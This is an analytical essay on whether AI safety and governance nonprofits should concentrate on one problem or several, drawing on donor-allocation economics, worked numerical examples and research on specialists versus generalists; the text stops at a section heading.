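# Whether AI nonprofits should concentrate on few problems or cover many

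## What makes an AI nonprofit focused or broad?

Nonprofit organisations that work on artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely in how many problems they address. Some work on AI safety, which means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, especially harm their makers did not intend. Others work on AI governance, which covers the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. Within either group, one organisation may spend years on a single danger while another runs programmes on a dozen.

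An organisation's scope covers the problems it works on, the kinds of work it does and the audiences it serves. A focused organisation works on a single problem or a few closely related ones. A broad organisation works on several problems, each of which could support an organisation of its own. These definitions are based on problems because people disagree most about how many problems to take on, but an organisation with few problems can still do many kinds of work or serve many audiences.

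### Problems, kinds of work and audiences

ControlAI (2026) gives its mission as averting the extinction risk from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, and names no other problem. Its *About Us* page lists legislation, press coverage, videos, infographics, digital and physical campaigns, events and direct work with policymakers. This makes it close to a "full-stack" organisation, the field's term for one that combines research, policy advice, lobbying and public campaigning. ControlAI began with cold outreach to every lawmaker in the United Kingdom, then expanded to the United States, Canada and Germany, and it plans to enter the remaining G7 countries. Fewer than fifteen people produced its first year of results. By the definition above, ControlAI is a focused organisation, even though its staff do many kinds of work.

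The AI Now Institute, which dates from 2017, is nearly the reverse, because its subjects vary far more than the kind of work it produces. It sorts its output into eleven research areas: accountability, biometrics, climate, geopolitics and industrial policy, healthcare, inequality, labour, markets and competition, privacy and surveillance, public interest AI, and safety and security. Several of these are broad enough to occupy an institute on their own. The institute calls itself a policy research institute and describes what it makes as "diagnosis and policy research", though its staff also testify to legislators and work with allied groups.

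Audience also varies independently of problem and kind of work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. That is one problem and mostly one kind of work, measurement, but METR publishes for the public, governments and companies. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the European AI Office. Adding an audience takes little extra work when it can read the same report as the others. It takes more when each country needs separate meetings with its politicians, although even that can be done with few staff. In Canada and Germany, with one employee in each, ControlAI increased the number of lawmakers it had briefed from about 50 to more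 than 100 in two months.

### The donor, the organisation and the field

Much of the argument about focus goes wrong because people reach an answer for a donor, an organisation or the whole field and then apply it to one of the others. A donor decides what to fund, while an organisation decides what its own staff work on. The field as a whole covers some problems and neglects others, usually without anyone having decided that it should.

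A donor can be broad even if each organisation it funds is narrow. It may even fund work that would be awkward for any single organisation to combine. Coefficient Giving, a large foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, funds scientific and technological progress as well as work to reduce the risks of new technologies such as AI. A campaign group with both aims would struggle to present a consistent message to the public. Foundations of this size choose among cause areas, the large classes of problems that donors compare, such as AI risk, biosecurity or global health.

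What a donor should fund also depends on other donors. *Doing good together*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a research institute with a $100,000 funding gap. A donor who treats everyone else's plans as fixed will credit a gift with the full value of closing that gap. But other donors would probably have filled it in time, and the gift frees them to spend their money elsewhere. 80,000 Hours calls treating others' plans as fixed "single-player" thinking. It recommends a "portfolio approach", in which people with shared aims ask what the best overall division of money and effort would be and push towards it. For example, one donor might learn about health thoroughly and pass on tips to the rest. A donor can then give to only one area as part of a group effort that covers many.

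The same reasoning explains how a field can cover many problems when each organisation in it covers one. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990), a philosophy of science paper, illustrates this with a fable about a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. X-ray crystallography gives any single chemist better odds than guesswork and model-building, so every chemist rationally chooses it, and the structure remains unsolved.

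Kitcher then did the algebra. Suppose there are N chemists, of whom n use X-rays. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that X-rays and model-building would succeed with unlimited staff, and let k measure how quickly each method responds to extra workers, with the earliest workers adding the most. On the simplifying assumption that the two methods never both succeed, the community's chance of an answer is

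p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

and it is greatest when

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

The community should split whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN, which can happen because there are many workers, the methods respond quickly to effort, or the better method is only slightly better. For example, with twenty chemists, k = 0.2, p₁ = 0.6 for X-rays and p₂ = 0.3 for models, the best split is about twelve on X-rays and eight on models. This gives a combined chance of success of just over 78%, compared with 59% if all twenty work on X-rays, even though X-rays are twice as promising.

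The same sum applies to separate problems instead of rival methods if each problem is weighted by its importance. If avoiding catastrophe requires success on every problem, the chances are multiplied instead of added, so a single problem with nobody working on it brings the product to zero. In both cases only the community is broad, since each chemist still works on a single problem.

This argument has two limitations. First, Kitcher also considered methods that yield little until enough people work on them. If the better method could absorb the whole community before its returns levelled off, everyone should join it, and a young field with few staff may well be in that position. Second, Kitcher's optimum assumes a "philosopher-monarch" who can assign people to tasks, but nobody assigns AI nonprofits to problems. If each nonprofit picks whatever looks most important, they can all end up working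 on the same problem.

### How the field grew

The safety side of the field at first consisted of two institutes. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, begins its history with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but in 2005 it turned to the dangers of AGI. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, joined it in the same decade. MIRI worked only on AGI, while Bostrom's institute studied threats to human survival in general, including AI. Both belonged to a small circle of donors and thinkers, and both treated the danger from AI mainly as a technical problem for researchers to solve.

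In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, and Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and others announced $1 billion for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy started its AI risk programme in 2016 and had made $330 million in grants by 2023. According to Campos and Schiff, this money paid for fellowships, conferences, courses, academic research and new organisations. The work became more varied, although technical research still dominated.

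Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and politicians became interested. The following year, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google over the risks, and the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement. Funders moved quickly into policy, officials and journalists wanted more time than the field's few experts had, and some members of the movement began protesting in the streets. Institutes that had only done research now had to decide whether to lobby as well.

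Campos and Schiff point out that a technical breakthrough can make any research direction or policy proposal obsolete, which makes donors wary of long commitments. An organisation that works on one problem depends for its survival on that problem continuing to matter. But a narrow team can follow a fast-moving subject more closely than a scattered one. Both points seem right, and which matters more will depend on the problem.

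### AI ethics and AI safety

That history leaves out a second community, usually called AI ethics, which focuses on harms AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The safety community worries chiefly about catastrophe. This split is the deepest in the field, and an organisation that wants to be broad has to decide whether to address both sets of concerns.

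*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how the two groups often explain the same failure differently. Safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame a social system that reproduces old inequities at scale. Critics of AI safety make what the paper calls the distraction argument, that speculative disasters draw limited attention, money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. Critics of AI ethics make the scoping argument, that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to implement. Both arguments are ultimately about scope. The distraction argument holds only if the two causes compete for the same resources, which is an empirical question, and the answer could be different for media attention than for foundation funding.

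To measure the gap, Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classified papers and authors by the keywords they matched. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. The 1% of authors with the most connections sat on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, a figure that fell only to 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The camps are real, but 51% of the authors with at least two papers had work that matched both keyword lists.

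AI ethics and AI safety are each broad fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts 3,550 papers, about half from each field, into 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks. Algorithmic management at work, environmental inequity and the lack of any appeal against automated decisions appear almost only in the ethics papers, while AI that recursively improves itself, collusion between AI agents and tampering with an agent's reward signal appear almost only in the safety papers. Both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, often from different angles. Their papers have grown more alike, with safety moving towards ethics more than the reverse, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound the same.

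The numbers 60 and 56 should be treated as rough, because the researchers drew up the categories themselves and one of them assigned the papers from titles and abstracts alone. The number of risks also depends on how finely the categories are divided. Any count of an organisation's problems has the same weakness. For example, what ControlAI calls "superintelligence" covers several entries in the safety catalogue. The definition of a broad organisation is therefore based on whether each problem could support an organisation of its own, rather than on the number of topics on a website.

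Shared labels can also mislead, because two organisations can both list safety and have almost no problem in common. The AI Now Institute includes "safety and security" among its eleven areas, but in November 2026 it highlighted an interview in which its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". ControlAI exists because of claims that AI could cause human extinction.

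### Why results are hard to measure

It is hard to check whether focused or broad AI organisations achieve more, because the disasters that safety groups most want to prevent are rare or have never happened. An extinction, as Campos and Schiff observe, would be unique and irreversible, so nobody could learn from it, and if it never happens, nobody can easily say which grant, if any, prevented it. Environmental groups, by contrast, can count species or test river water. AI ethics groups can measure their results somewhat more easily than safety groups, since a biased hiring system has victims who can be found.

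Grants are also hard to evaluate because a grant's value is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If ten other teams are pursuing a researcher's idea, that researcher's success may have changed very little. The field's most common example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it sped up a dangerous race. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant gave the funder some influence over safety. Campos and Schiff describe the dispute but cannot resolve it. The two sides don't even agree on whether the grant did good or harm, let alone how much.

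Organisations therefore point to indirect signs. ControlAI reports that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, that more than 110 have done so, and that constituents in Britain and the United States have sent over 160,000 messages through its tools. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares its recruitment of lawmakers with that of eight other UK campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. It concludes that further funding is likely to be among the most cost-effective options for people who take the extinction risk seriously. Recruitment rates are decent evidence that a team recruits well, but whether that lowers the risk of extinction depends on how politics works. A bill in parliament is also only an indirect sign. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban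 on 'superintelligent' AI* confirms that ControlAI drew up the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, but it is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law.

Other organisations cite different evidence of their influence. METR notes that many AI developers have adopted policies that build on an approach it prototyped. The AI Now Institute says its leaders were invited to advise the US Federal Trade Commission in 2021. There is no common measure for comparing a lawmaker's signature, a company policy and an advisory role with a regulator. How much people value each depends on where they already think the danger lies, so a ranking of focused and broad organisations would mostly reflect the views of whoever compiled it.

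The case for either kind of organisation has to rely on less direct evidence: the economics of giving, research on specialists and generalists in other fields, and what happened to AI organisations that narrowed their work or kept it broad. This evidence should help determine when an AI nonprofit, given its actual staff and money, does more good by concentrating on one problem than by taking on several, and how many kinds of work it should do on each problem.

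## When do returns favour one problem, and when several?

The best-known argument for concentration is about donors. In *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued that someone who gives modest sums and cares only about the recipients should give only to the worthiest charity. An AI nonprofit faces a similar choice about its staff and money. Landsburg's proof shows why his argument fits some nonprofits much better than others.

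### Landsburg's argument and its proof

Suppose a donor gives $100 to the aid charity CARE, judging that no other charity would do more good with it. The gift is too small to noticeably reduce world hunger, so CARE is still the best place for the next $100. Landsburg contrasts this with investment, where one purchase of Microsoft shares meets much of an investor's need for technology stocks. Suppose instead that a stranger announces a $100 gift to CARE. Few donors would then move their own gift to the American Cancer Society. If a stranger's $100 doesn't change which charity comes first, the donor's own earlier $100 shouldn't either.

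The proof takes a little calculus. Let U(x, y, z) be the total benefit when three charities have x, y and z dollars from everyone else. A donor with C dollars adds Δx, Δy and Δz, which must sum to C. If C is small beside the charities' budgets, benefit rises in almost a straight line over so short a stretch, and

U(x + Δx, y + Δy, z + Δz) ≈ U(x, y, z) + (∂U/∂x)Δx + (∂U/∂y)Δy + (∂U/∂z)Δz.

Each derivative is a marginal return, the extra good that the next dollar would do at that charity. The donor can't change the first term. The other three add up to C times a weighted average of the marginal returns, and the donor's split determines the weights. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the donor does best by giving everything to the charity with the highest marginal return.

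The argument for giving to only one charity also applies to donors who care about two different things. *A Mathematical Explanation of Why Charity Donations Shouldn’t Be Diversified* considers a donor who wants to save both antelopes and babies. The marginal return at each charity is the number of additional antelopes or babies a dollar saves, multiplied by how much the donor values saving one more. Unless the two returns are equal, the donor should give everything to the charity with the higher one. The argument requires the donor to value antelopes and babies on a single scale, which some people refuse to do.

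*The one charity theorem*, an informal version of the proof, extends the argument to donated time and politics. It implies that someone with a little influence over a system as large as a government should usually press only one issue. The proof can fail where benefit jumps at a threshold, or where the giver is large compared with the recipient. Thresholds matter less often than they seem to. For example, if a small donor to a crowdfunding project doesn't know what others will give, their donation slightly raises the chance of reaching the target, and that chance rises smoothly with the amount they give.

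Felix Salmon, an early critic, objected in *On giving to charity* to the premise that the giving budget is fixed. He gave to public radio without thinking it the most deserving cause, and doubted that the money would otherwise have gone to starving children. The objection is stronger for a nonprofit than for a donor, because a second programme may attract a grant that the first could never have won. Such a grant takes no money from the first programme, although the second will still take up managers' time.

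Most donors split their giving among several charities. Null, an economist, asked more than 200 donors to divide a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. Most gave to more than one development charity, even though the charities had similar missions and some attracted more matching money than others. By splitting, they gave up matching funds worth 25% of their gifts. About two-thirds of those who split did so for the personal satisfaction of giving, and the rest seemed to want to reduce the risk of achieving little. Neither motive is a good guide for an organisation that wants to do as much good as possible.

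### A small budget and a large one

A worked example shows where the argument stops holding. Suppose the benefit from work on a problem is

a × ln(S + x),

where S is what others spend on the problem and x is what the organisation spends, both in millions of dollars, and a measures how much progress matters. The marginal return is a/(S + x), so it falls as spending rises. This fall is what economists mean by diminishing returns.

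Suppose progress on problem A matters three times as much as progress on problem B (a = 30 versus 10), but others already spend five times as much on A (S = 100 versus 20). The first dollar then does more good on B, at a rate of 0.50 units of benefit per million dollars, compared with 0.30 on A.

The logarithm is a simplification, but Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a reason for using it. The paper models a field as many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude. If hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average, and people solve the easy ones first, each doubling of total effort brings roughly the same benefit, as with a logarithm. In one simulation, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last and effort spread evenly across them, the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort was about a quarter of its level at 200 units,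 compared with a fifth under a pure logarithm.

Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can be inaccurate near the beginning or end of a field, and parts of AI safety are still near the beginning. Some tasks don't follow it at all. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a backyard full of rubbish, where each dollar spent on hauling it away removes about as much as the last.

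An organisation with 2 million to spend should put it all into B, for a gain of 10 × ln(22/20) = 0.95. Splitting it evenly between A and B would gain 0.79, and putting it all into A would gain 0.59. Two million is too little to change which problem has the higher marginal return, since B's falls only from 0.50 to 0.45.

An organisation with 50 million should fund both problems. After it has spent 13.3 million on B, the marginal return there has dropped to 0.30, level with A. From then on it should keep the two returns equal by sending three of every four further dollars to A. It ends up with 22.5 million in B and 27.5 million in A, for a gain of 14.8, compared with 12.5 if everything went to B and 12.2 if everything went to A. An even split does almost as well as the best one, so the exact proportions hardly matter.

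This is the main exception to Landsburg's rule, and it explains why foundations spread their money. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, accepts that in simple cases a donor does the most expected good by giving to one charity. More realistic cases provide reasons to split, but Snowden argues that the most persuasive reasons apply to large grant-making institutions, not to typical individuals. Some large funders also practise worldview diversification, dividing money among several plausible views of what matters most.

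A small giver can run into the same limit if the recipient is small too. Ben Kuhn's *How many causes should you give to?* compares a $200,000 gift to UNICEF with the same gift to 80,000 Hours. UNICEF could simply buy more textbooks, but 80,000 Hours cost about $200,000 a year to run at the time, and a young organisation can't grow overnight. Reducing Suffering's *When should altruists be financially risk-averse?* adds that a start-up's first employees may be far better qualified than the next people it could hire, so the first donations often matter much more than later ones.

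Many problems in AI are small in this sense, so a nonprofit that is tiny relative to the whole field of AI governance can still be large relative to a neglected problem within it. If the example also includes a problem C, with a = 0.5 and only half a million of outside spending, the first dollar spent on C earns 1.0 per million, twice the rate on B. That return halves once the organisation has spent half a million of its own. An organisation with 2 million should now put about 0.57 million into C and the rest into B, which raises its gain from 0.95 to 1.07.

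### When others are choosing too

The example treats S as fixed, although other organisations are also deciding what to do. Suppose twenty-five organisations with 2 million each look at the same figures at the same time. Each correctly concludes that B is the better choice. Together they put 50 million into B and gain 12.5. If about fourteen of them had chosen A instead, the group would have gained almost 14.8.

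Kuhn describes the same trap with 100 donors who have $1,000 each, where the best overall division is $70,000 to one charity and $30,000 to another. If all the donors give to their favourite at once, it gets the full $100,000. To avoid this, each donor could give $700 to the first charity and $300 to the second, or donors could give in turn after checking what earlier donors have done. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?* relies on donors giving in turn. People fund the best charity until it has no room for more money, and later donors move on to the next.

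Taking turns suits organisations better than splitting. A nonprofit that divides a team of eight between two problems may end up with two teams too small to be useful, whereas donors can divide $1,000 with almost no loss. But taking turns depends on up-to-date information about what others are doing, and Kuhn doubted that charities reported their finances often enough for it to work well.

### Fixed and shared costs

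In the example so far, an organisation could work on a problem with any sum, however small. In practice a programme has a fixed cost, an amount it must spend before it produces anything useful. Someone has to learn the subject, meet the people who work on it and earn their trust. The table shows the results if this fixed cost is 0.5 million per programme.

| Budget (millions) | Division | Gain with no fixed cost | Gain with fixed costs |
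|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All to B | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 2 | Even split | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 50 | All to B | 12.53 | 12.46 |
| 50 | 22.5 to B, 27.5 to A | 14.83 | 14.59 |

Fixed costs barely affect the large organisation. For the small one, splitting reduces the benefit by about a sixth without fixed costs and by almost half with them. Fixed costs also remove its reason to take on problem C. If it had to set up two programmes, it would gain 0.59 from B and C together, less than the 0.72 it gets from B alone.

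Fixed costs affect mid-sized organisations most. They raise the budget at which A is worth adding from 13.3 million to about 21 million. Below that, the extra return on A is too small to cover the cost of starting it.

If two programmes can share their fixed costs, the threshold for adding the second falls again. An organisation whose existing researchers and political contacts can serve A at no extra set-up cost should add it once its budget reaches about 14 million. A small organisation still does better by concentrating. With a single fixed cost for both programmes, splitting 2 million evenly gains 0.59, compared with 0.72 from spending it all on the problem with the higher return, because half the money goes to the problem with the lower return.

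Work that advances both problems at once could change the small organisation's answer. A law that makes AI developers report serious incidents, for example, might help against both cyberattacks and loss of control. Suppose each dollar of joint work does as much for A as some fraction f of a dollar spent on A alone, and likewise for B. The joint work then yields 0.30f + 0.50f, which exceeds the 0.50 from B alone when f is above 0.625, or about 63 cents on the dollar. An organisation that claims its programmes reinforce each other should be able to point to work that roughly meets that standard, not just to a shared accountant.

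### Problems that depend on each other

Another of Snowden's exceptions arises when funding one cause changes how much good money for another can do. In the extreme case, solving one problem does no good unless the other is solved too. For example, a technique for making AI systems safe and a law requiring companies to use it may each achieve little without the other.

Suppose nobody else is working on either half, and the organisation's benefit is the smaller of its gains on A and B. Putting all 2 million into B would then achieve nothing. The best division is about 1.24 million for A and 0.76 million for B, which produces a gain of 0.37 on each. A gets more because the same amount of money produces a smaller gain there.

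Usually, though, others are already at work, and if the problems depend on one another, that is a reason to find the bottleneck. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) models donors who care only about the worst-funded of the charities they approve of. In its example, two donors have enough money to give four charities $250 each. If each donor splits her money evenly among the charities she approves of, the charities receive unequal amounts. They receive $250 each when one donor gives only to the first three and the other concentrates entirely on the fourth.

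The same holds when the chances of success on two problems multiply. If those chances are p and q, raising p slightly is worth q times the increase, and raising q slightly is worth p times the increase. Both are ordinary marginal returns, so a small organisation should still compare them and choose the larger. In the discussion *On charities and linear utility*, a critic of splitting replied that two gifts do more together than one larger gift too rarely for most individuals to worry about. That seems right for individuals, but it is less convincing for an organisation that is the only one working on both halves of a problem.

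### Returns that rise with expertise

The large organisation splits its work across several problems because returns on each one diminish. Expertise and reputation can favour concentrating on one. Staff who spend years on a problem may get better at it, and a reputation in one area may bring opportunities that a newcomer would not get.

Suppose that concentrating on one problem makes every dollar more productive. The organisation with 50 million gains 14.8 from splitting. It could match that on A alone if concentration made its money about 28% more productive, and on B alone if the increase were about 36%. If the increase is above 28%, it should stop splitting and put everything into A. The small organisation was right to avoid A, but A can absorb 50 million with a smaller fall in returns than B.

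A 28% bonus may be achievable, but whether specialists gain that much is an empirical question. The calculation also overstates the case for concentration, because a division of 25 million can employ its own specialists. An organisation of that size could get most of the benefit of expertise by having each team work on one problem.

### Hedging

A risk-neutral organisation, meaning one that values a gamble at its average outcome, should accept a higher chance of failure in return for a higher average gain. Many people would still want to split because any single bet might fail. Suppose A and B each have an independent 50% chance of being worthless to work on, and are otherwise worth twice as much as the figures above, so the averages are unchanged. If the organisation with 2 million puts everything into B, it has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Splitting lowers that chance to 25% but reduces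 the average gain from 0.95 to 0.79.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that benevolence gives no support to splitting money between problems to avoid having achieved nothing. The people a donor wants to help don't care whose money saved them, so a donor who splits for this reason is protecting their own record.

In one example, two agents called Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm and a risky one that saves either none or four. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both agents play safe, they save four lives and do some harm. If both take the risk, they still save four lives for certain and do no harm. Each agent's caution about their own results therefore makes the joint result worse. AI nonprofits that each hedge on their own could make the same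 mistake.

The philosopher Lara Buchak disagrees about how much risk a benevolent person may avoid. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* considers a donor with $200 and two charities, each of which does one or two units of good per $100. Buchak allows the donor to give less weight to unlikely good outcomes, for instance by squaring the probability of doing at least that well.

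Suppose two charities each have an independent 50% chance of being the more effective kind. To a cautious donor with $200, giving it all to either one is worth 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5, while splitting it is worth 2 + 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 2.625. The donor therefore splits the money, even though the average outcome is 3 in both cases. Snowden replies that people may be cautious on their own behalf but should maximise expected welfare when acting for others.

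Even on Buchak's view, a donor who wants to hedge often doesn't need to split their donations. If everyone else is giving to one of two charities, a cautious donor should give everything to the other, because that hedges the total. A commenter on *A Mathematical Explanation of Why Charity Donations Shouldn't Be Diversified* gives the example of a $10 million fund that already holds 90% government bonds. Someone who manages 0.1% of it has no reason to buy more bonds for the sake of balance. An AI nonprofit is in much the same position, and any hedging the field needs will mostly come from different organisations working on different problems.

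An organisation has some practical reasons for caution. If its one problem stops mattering, it may have to close, and a team that took years to build will scatter. Estimates of expected benefit should include that loss, which is smaller if the staff can easily find similar work elsewhere. Morale is another reason. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences...*, concludes that some short-term caution may be reasonable for people who would otherwise lose the motivation to give. Staff who see no results for years might also lose motivation.

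### Small trials

Working on a second problem can also be worthwhile because of what the organisation learns. Suppose it thinks a for problem A is equally likely to be 0 or 60. The average is still 30, so B still looks better. Suppose also that spending half a million on A would reveal the true value, ignoring fixed costs.

If the organisation has only 2 million to spend, running the trial makes almost no difference to the expected gain. Half the time, the organisation finds that A is worthless and puts the remaining 1.5 million into B, for a gain of 0.72. The other half, it puts everything into A and gains 1.19. The average is 0.96, compared with 0.95 for ignoring A.

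The trial is much more valuable when the organisation has 10 million to spend over several years. The average gain rises 18%, from 4.05 to 4.80, because the organisation can use the result to direct far more money. If it had learned nothing from the trial, the average gain would have fallen by only about 0.02.

Charles Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, develops a rule for cases where nobody can put probabilities on the unknowns. The rule minimises the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between what a planner achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. If an established policy yields W and a new one yields somewhere between L and U, with W in between, the share for the new policy should be

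(U − W) / (U − L).

In the worked example, suppose B is known to yield 0.50 per million and A could yield anything from 0 to 0.60. The share for A is then 0.10/0.60, or one-sixth, which makes the worst regret the same in both directions. If A turns out to yield 0.60, the organisation forgoes 0.10 per million on the five-sixths of its money that went to B, and if A yields nothing, it forgoes 0.50 per million on the sixth that went to A.

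Manski's rule becomes more useful when the planner applies it repeatedly. In an invented example, a school district knows that pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under its usual curriculum. It knows only that the average under a new preparatory programme must lie between 0 and 4 years. The district starts by enrolling 32.5% of pupils in the new programme. As the first pupils move through high school, the range of possible results narrows and the share enrolled rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. The district splits its pupils only temporarily and ends up concentrating on the option that worked.

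AI nonprofits can't always learn this way. The school district sees how many pupils finish each grade, but a team trying to prevent an unprecedented disaster may never see whether it succeeded. Trials work better for narrower questions, such as whether legislators will take meetings or whether a research method produces anything. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* notes that active donors to several charities may find it easier to get information about each. A small programme can give an organisation similar access to a new field. The information is only worth paying for if the organisation is prepared to close the programme or move most of its money into the new field.

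### When the estimates are poor

All of this depends on numbers that nobody knows well. One argument against concentration is that an organisation shouldn't stake everything on a guess such as a = 30.

*The one charity theorem* argues for acting on the best available guess, because the average already accounts for uncertainty about the returns. In the worked example, B stays ahead for a small organisation unless the ratio between the two returns is wrong by a factor of more than 1.67. Estimates about AI could easily be wrong by more than that. But if the organisation splits its money, some will certainly go to the worse problem, and splitting doesn't help it tell which problem that is.

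A Bayesian argument for diversified giving tries to do better. A standard Bayesian averages the returns over every plausible model of the world and then picks the best option. The alternative is to pick the best option under each model and then average the picks. If θ is a model, P(θ) its probability, u the returns and w the division of the budget, the result is

w* = ∫ argmax_w (E_θ[u] · w) dP(θ),

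and each problem's share equals the probability that it is the best one. A slight change in the estimates no longer moves the whole budget from one problem to another. An extreme view with a 5% chance of being right controls only 5% of the money.

Dividing a budget according to each problem's chance of being the best can lower the average return. Suppose B yields 0.50 per million for certain, while A has a 70% chance of yielding 0.20 and a 30% chance of yielding 0.53, an average of about 0.30. The rule allocates 30% of the budget to A because A is best in 30% of cases. This reduces the average return from 0.50 to 0.44, because the allocation depends on how often A is better but not on how small its advantage is. The rule would also give only 5% to a problem that had a 5% chance of being a thousand times more valuable than any other. Some people would welcome that as protection against far-fetched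 claims, but it departs from maximising expected good and needs a separate justification.

*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a different argument, from research on investment. When every option is highly and similarly uncertain, an equal split comes close to maximising the expected return under the worst plausible model. For AI work, however, the worst plausible model of almost any project is that it achieves nothing or does harm, so this rule gives little help in choosing between projects.

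Poor estimates also matter in ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but less. A very high estimate is more likely than a middling one to be too high by chance, so a careful organisation should move its estimates towards the average, and move them further when the evidence is weaker. If it moves both returns halfway to their mean, B's falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and A's rises from 0.30 to 0.35. B's return is still higher, so the organisation with 2 million should still spend everything on B. But as spending on B grows, its return now falls to A's level sooner. With fixed costs included, the budget at which a second programme becomes worthwhile drops from about 21 million to about 12 million.

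## Do specialists outperform generalists elsewhere?

In the worked example, an organisation with 50 million should put everything into one problem only if doing so makes its money about 28% more productive. That gain is hard to measure for AI nonprofits, but researchers have compared specialists with generalists among mathematicians, restaurants, protest groups and companies. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different outcomes, such as citations, survival and share prices. These are all imperfect stand-ins for the good a nonprofit does.

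### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

The best evidence comes from a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some people but not others. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) uses the collapse of the Soviet Union, which it dates to 1989. The Soviet government had stopped its mathematicians from publishing abroad or working with foreigners, so outsiders knew little about their results. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the barriers fell, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

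Soviet mathematicians had contributed far more to some subfields, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, than to others. The collapse of the Soviet Union therefore sped up progress in those subfields much more than in the rest, and mathematicians elsewhere did not cause the difference.

The researchers followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000, all of whom had published at least four papers before the collapse. They measured each person's breadth as

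1 − √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₃₃²),

where each s is the share of that person's papers in one of 33 subfields. Specialists had published in only one subfield, which gives a score of 0. Generalists were the 10% with the highest scores, above 0.29, or roughly what an even split between two subfields produces. The generalists had been more productive before 1989, so the researchers also matched 2,038 of them with specialists who had similar publication records. The results were much the same.

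The table shows how output changed after 1989, when "fast" subfields received the most new Soviet work. Teodoridis and colleagues estimate that the specialists' gain in fast subfields, relative to the gap in slow ones, was 37% for papers and 83% for papers weighted by citations. The second row combines these estimates with the first row to give the overall change.

| Comparison | Papers | Papers weighted by citations |
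|---|---|---|
| Specialists against generalists, slow subfields | −8% | −22% |
| Specialists against generalists, fast subfields | +26% | +43% |
| Specialists in fast subfields against specialists in slow ones | +5% (not statistically significant) | +16% |
| Generalists in fast subfields against generalists in slow ones | −23% | −37% |

To explain this pattern, Teodoridis and colleagues assume that researchers make discoveries by combining existing knowledge. In a slow subfield, specialists gradually use up the promising combinations, while generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. Long practice with one method can also keep people from noticing a better one. In a 1942 experiment, the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people five water-jug problems that all had the same laborious solution, then others that also had a much simpler one. None of them noticed the simpler solution, compared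 with more than 60% of a group Luchins had warned to be careful.

Specialists in a fast subfield have less need to borrow ideas from other subjects because their own has a steady supply of new ones. They also understand new work sooner, while generalists have to divide their reading among several subjects. Other mathematicians noticed the difference, and specialists' number of different collaborators in fast subfields rose by as much as 59% relative to generalists', compared with the change in slow subfields. Competition for jobs from Soviet émigrés doesn't seem to explain the results, because the same results held in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians.

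The gains of 26% and 43% fall on either side of the 28% that the large organisation would need. But they overstate how much specialising adds to the total, because generalists in fast subfields lost more than specialists gained. Part of the gap may be attention and collaborators moving from generalists to specialists, which matters for a mathematician's career but doesn't help a nonprofit do more good.

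### What the mathematicians imply for AI

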